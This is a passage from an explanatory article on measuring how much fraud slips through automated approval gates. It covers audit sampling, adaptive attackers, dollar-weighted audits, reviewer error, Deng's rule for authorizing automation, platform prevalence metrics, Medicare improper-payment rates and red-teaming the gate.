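Reviewers can find a shaped item without recognizing an attack, because audits find bad items on ordinary days too. A 1% audit of the example gate finds an average of 0.9 bad items on an ordinary day and 2.9 on a day with the 200 shaped items. An alarm set to go off at three or more bad items would sound on about 55% of attack days and 6% of ordinary days. Reviewers can do better by also comparing the bad items with each other, since two claims that share a device, a delivery address or an edited photograph are stronger evidence of an attack than a slightly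 high count.

Once reviewers find one such item, they can search the approved pool for others like it. This is a good way to stop a campaign, but the operator must keep the results out of the rate estimate, because reviewers are searching where fraud is likely.

Auditing over a longer period makes the operator more likely to catch an attacker, but it also gives the attacker time to get more items approved. If the attacker submits 20 items a day for ten days, a 1% audit has an 87% chance of finding at least one of them, but up to 200 will have passed by then.

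### Counting money instead of items

The number of bad approvals can be a poor guide to the loss. Deng compared the fraudulent share of approved payments with the fraudulent share of their total value. In two days of European card payments, the share by value was 3.17 times the share by count. In a set of bitcoin transactions, the ratio was 0.043 because the approved illicit transactions were small.

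Strategic agents widen the gap by choosing valuable frauds. Suppose approved payments in the running example average $50 and the 200 shaped ones are $2,000 each. Selective risk is then 0.32% by count, but about 8% of the approved money goes to fraud.

An operator can sample dollars instead of payments by picking random dollars from the day's approved total and auditing the payments they belong to. A $2,000 payment is then 40 times as likely to be picked as a $50 one. The share of picks that land on bad payments estimates the share of the money lost, and the binomial bound applies directly. With 149 picks, the operator would hit shaped payments about 12 times on average, while a simple random sample of 149 payments would probably contain none.

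### When reviewers are wrong

All these calculations assume that a full check reveals the truth. If reviewers miss a share η of bad items and wrongly flag a share φ of good ones, the rate they report is

reported rate = (1 − η) · r + φ · (1 − r)

where r is the true rate. When r is small, false alarms can swamp everything else. With a true rate of 0.1%, a miss rate of 20% and false flags on 1% of good items, reviewers would report 1.08%, more than ten times the truth. A second, independent check of every flagged item removes most of this error cheaply, because there are few flagged items.

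Missed fraud is harder to correct because a second check of flagged items doesn't include it. It also makes a clean sample weaker evidence. Supporting a 2% limit takes 149 clean audits if reviewers catch every bad item, 186 if they miss 20%, and 299 if they miss half.

Estimating the miss rate from audit results alone rarely works. Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied Greek energy firms that may evade excise tax in *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They treat a firm with no confirmed fraud as unknown, because the authority may never have audited it or the audit may have missed fraud. In an artificial example with 30 fraudulent firms, 10 of them hidden, the true miss rate was 33%. Their model estimated 23%, with an 80% interval from 6% to 36%. The model started from an assumed average of 24%, so the data barely changed the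 estimate.

A constant miss rate doesn't affect the ranking of firms by risk, and that ranking is enough for choosing whom to inspect. The authority had already reinspected two of the six firms that the model ranked highest in the real data, and found that both had broken the rules. Measuring residual risk also requires the miss rate itself, which an operator can measure directly by slipping known bad items into the reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch.

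### Deciding whether the evidence supports automation

A sample describes the past, so a limit on today's error rate also needs the assumption about change that Deng proved unavoidable. Deng's framework makes that assumption an explicit number and charges for it. The system may approve items above a given threshold automatically only if

upper bound on the past error rate + L · (average age of the audits) ≤ the chosen limit

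where L is the largest rise in the error rate that the operator allows for per day. The upper bound is a version of the binomial one that remains valid when the error rate varies. Items that no threshold justifies approving go to reviewers.

Old audits therefore count for less. With a 2% limit and 95% confidence, the minimum number of clean audits depends on how much of the limit the allowance for change uses up:

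| Allowance for change | Clean audits needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 149 |
| 1 percentage point | 299 |
| 1.5 percentage points | 598 |
| 2 percentage points | No number is enough |

These minimums apply to one threshold on one day. Deng's main test covered 40 approval thresholds and repeated the decision every day. By the paper's formula, that raises the minimum without any allowance to about 390 clean audits on the first day and about 860 on the last.

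The test used 334,125 payments made over 112 days from IEEE-CIS, a public collection of online payments. Of these, 3.7% were fraudulent. With a 10% audit rate and labels that arrived three days late, the system automatically approved 84.4% of payments, and 1.38% of those were fraudulent, under the limit of 2%. People reviewed 24.1% of all payments, including the approved payments they audited.

On the first day, labels had come in for 6,643 audits with an average age of 15 days, and 85 of them had found fraud, a rate of 1.28%. The upper bound was 1.91%, so the rule allowed the system to approve automatically. It approved 2,777 payments and sent 490 to reviewers, who also audited 308 of the approved ones. The fraud rate among the approved payments later turned out to be 1.48%.

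### Why a 10% audit rate needed the least review

Auditing more items can reduce the total work. Deng compared four audit rates in a separate run, with the same three-day delay. If a is the share of items approved automatically and q is the audit rate, the share that people review is

(1 − a) + q · a

Working back from Deng's totals gives this split:

| Audit rate | Sent to reviewers before a decision | Audited after approval | Total reviewed |
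| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 23.2% | 3.8% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 26.7% | 37.6% |

An audit rate of 5% provides too little evidence to support the more generous thresholds, so reviewers have to decide more cases. Doubling the rate to 10% adds 4.7 percentage points of audits and saves 8.5 points of other reviews. Doubling it again to 20% adds 9.1 points of audits and saves only 2.8 points of other reviews, because the system already approves most of the payments it safely can.

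The best rate depends on the data. With no delay, a 20% rate required the least review on both the European card payments and the bitcoin transactions. The average workload can also hide busy days. In the IEEE-CIS data, a team able to review 30% of payments would have had too much work on about 9% of days.

### What the assumed limit on change leaves open

The headline result uses L = 0, so it allows for no rise in fraud after the audits. When Deng allowed for a rise in the fraud rate of 0.02 percentage points a day, the share of payments approved automatically fell from 84.4% to 53%. At 0.05 points a day, it fell to 5.4%.

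An adaptive attacker can exceed such an allowance overnight. In the running example, the allowance is 0.02 points a day and audits are 15 days old on average, so the total allowance is 0.3 points. An attack with 200 shaped items raises selective risk by 0.22 points, which is within the allowance. An attack with 400 raises it by 0.44 points, which exceeds it. The gate would keep approving items, because labels from the attack would arrive only after the delay and would then be a small part of a long record.

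Guessing L too low is far more dangerous than guessing it too high. In simulations where the true risk was slightly above the limit, the system wrongly authorized automation in at most 4% of cases when L was correct. That rose to as much as 61% when L was set to half its true value, and to almost 100% when L was set to zero. Setting L to 1.5 times its true value made wrongful authorization very rare, but it also cut the average chance of authorizing a safe system from 29.5% to 1.2%. Deng tried to set L from past audits and found them too sparse to be useful. The operator therefore has to choose L by judgment, and a history without attacks is weak evidence of what an attacker could do.

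The audits in these tests were also simulated. The public data contain no real audits or analysts' decisions, so Deng revealed the known labels of randomly chosen payments after a fixed delay. The tests show how audit rates, delays and workload interact. They don't show how much fraud a working system would let through, because real reviewers would make mistakes and real attackers would react.

### How existing programs measure what gets through

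Social media platforms call their estimate of residual risk prevalence. Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, a survey by Facebook researchers, distinguish two versions. One is the share of posts that break the rules without getting caught. The other counts how often people see them:

prevalence = views of violating posts / views of all posts

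Counting views weights each violation by how many people see it, much as counting dollars weights each fraud by the amount lost. One scam with a million views matters more than a thousand scams that nobody sees. But severe harms such as child exploitation can be too rare to measure this way. To support an upper limit of one violating view in a million, reviewers would need to check a sample of about three million views and find no violations. Facebook instead tracked the share of its enforcement actions that began with an automated flag, which doesn't measure how many violations it missed.

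Prevalence can also rise after successful enforcement, because people who break the rules on purpose change their methods. A rise therefore doesn't prove that the new model is worse than the previous one.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues show that a filter can be highly accurate and still miss most violations. A filter that removed comments containing any of ten keywords was nearly 95% accurate, mostly because 94% of comments were harmless, but it caught only a third of the toxic ones. They recommend that platforms report both precision and recall, which is the share of violations that the platform removes.

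They then tested their stratified method on six Reddit communities, labeling 400 comments from December 2022 in each for personal attacks. The method needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision, even though they had trained the classifier on a different community.

| Community | Personal attacks among visible comments | Highest possible recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r/politics | 7.0% | 10% |
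| r/AskReddit | 4.8% | 13% |
| r/wow | 4.3% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 18% |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 41% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 84% |

The recall figures are upper limits because the researchers could not see the removed comments and assumed that every one was a personal attack. This assumption especially inflates the figure for r/legaladvice, whose moderators remove many comments for being off topic. The first column, which measures residual risk, doesn't depend on the assumption.

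Fraud teams can approve a random share of payments, whatever their score, as a control group. Tax and colleagues note that this gives unbiased labels but deliberately lets some fraud through. In the running example, approving a random 1% of the 10,000 items held for review would release about nine bad ones a day. At $500 each, they would cost about $4,550 a day. A control group shows what would have happened to the items that the system stops, so it can reveal that a threshold is too strict. To measure the approved pool, the operator still has to check approved items or wait for their outcomes.

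The US government publishes one of the largest estimates of this kind for Medicare, its health insurance program mainly for older people. Reviewers check a random sample of claims against the payment rules. Fierce Healthcare reports that the improper-payment rate in traditional Medicare was 6.55%, or $28.83 billion, in fiscal year 2025, down from 7.66% the year before. MedPAC (2026), which advises Congress on Medicare, puts the total at $56.7 billion for traditional Medicare, private Medicare plans and drug coverage combined.

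Not all improper payments are fraudulent. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026), from the agency that runs Medicare, explains that the improper payment rate includes underpayments and payments without enough paperwork to judge. The rate could therefore overstate fraud, since it counts payments to a clinic that treated a patient but lost the notes. It may also miss fraud supported by perfectly forged notes. Nobody can tell the size of either error from the rate alone.

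The average also hides large differences. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Issues CERT Medicare Claims Error Rate for 2025* gives a rate of 11.8% for skilled nursing facilities, or $4.3 billion. These facilities received about 8% of the payments but accounted for 15% of the improper ones. The rate for everything else was about 6.1%. The error rate of an approval gate should likewise be broken down by product, region and score range, because a fraudster will look for the weakest part.

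### Attacking the gate on purpose

Random samples measure how much fraud is in the approved pool, but not how much there would be if more people attempted it. If nobody has tried to exploit a threshold yet, the sample will be clean however weak the threshold is. Tax and colleagues say that fraud control lacks methods for finding attacks that a platform would allow but nobody has observed. They suggest borrowing attack trees from cybersecurity, which map the possible routes to an attacker's goal.

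A red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf, can try those routes. It changes known bad items in ways a real attacker could, then counts how many reach the gate's approval threshold, not how many flip the model's label. The test should also cover other steps in the process, such as retry limits and any second model.

The red team measures the chance that an attempt succeeds. The damage also depends on how many people try:

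bad approvals from an attack = number of attempts × chance that an attempt passes

Suppose that 40 out of 100 shaped items pass. For the running example, with 90 ordinary bad approvals a day, this gives:

| Attempts a day | Bad approvals | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90 | 0.10% |
| 50 | 110 | 0.12% |
| 500 | 290 | 0.32% |
| 5,000 | 2,090 | 2.27% |

A random sample could not reliably distinguish the first two rows, though the gate is equally weak in all four. In the last row, 3,000 failed attempts would also go to reviewers, more than they could handle. The operator needs sampling to find out which row it is in today and the red team to find out how quickly the risk would grow. This also gives the operator a better basis for choosing Deng's L than a quiet history does.

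If reviewers find no bad items in a random sample of 149 approvals, the error rate in that pool is probably below 2%. If a red team tries one attack 149 times and it always fails, that attack probably succeeds less than 2% of the time, provided that the items are typical of those a real attacker would use. A better attack might still succeed every time. The red team has to repeat the test whenever the operator changes the threshold or retrains the model.

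Red-team items that pass automatic approval can also test the auditors, who may catch most ordinary fraud but miss fraud designed to look genuine. If auditors miss half of the designed fraud they review, a 1% audit has a 63% chance of exposing at least one of 200 such items, compared with 87% if they miss none. With only 20 such items, the chance is 10%.
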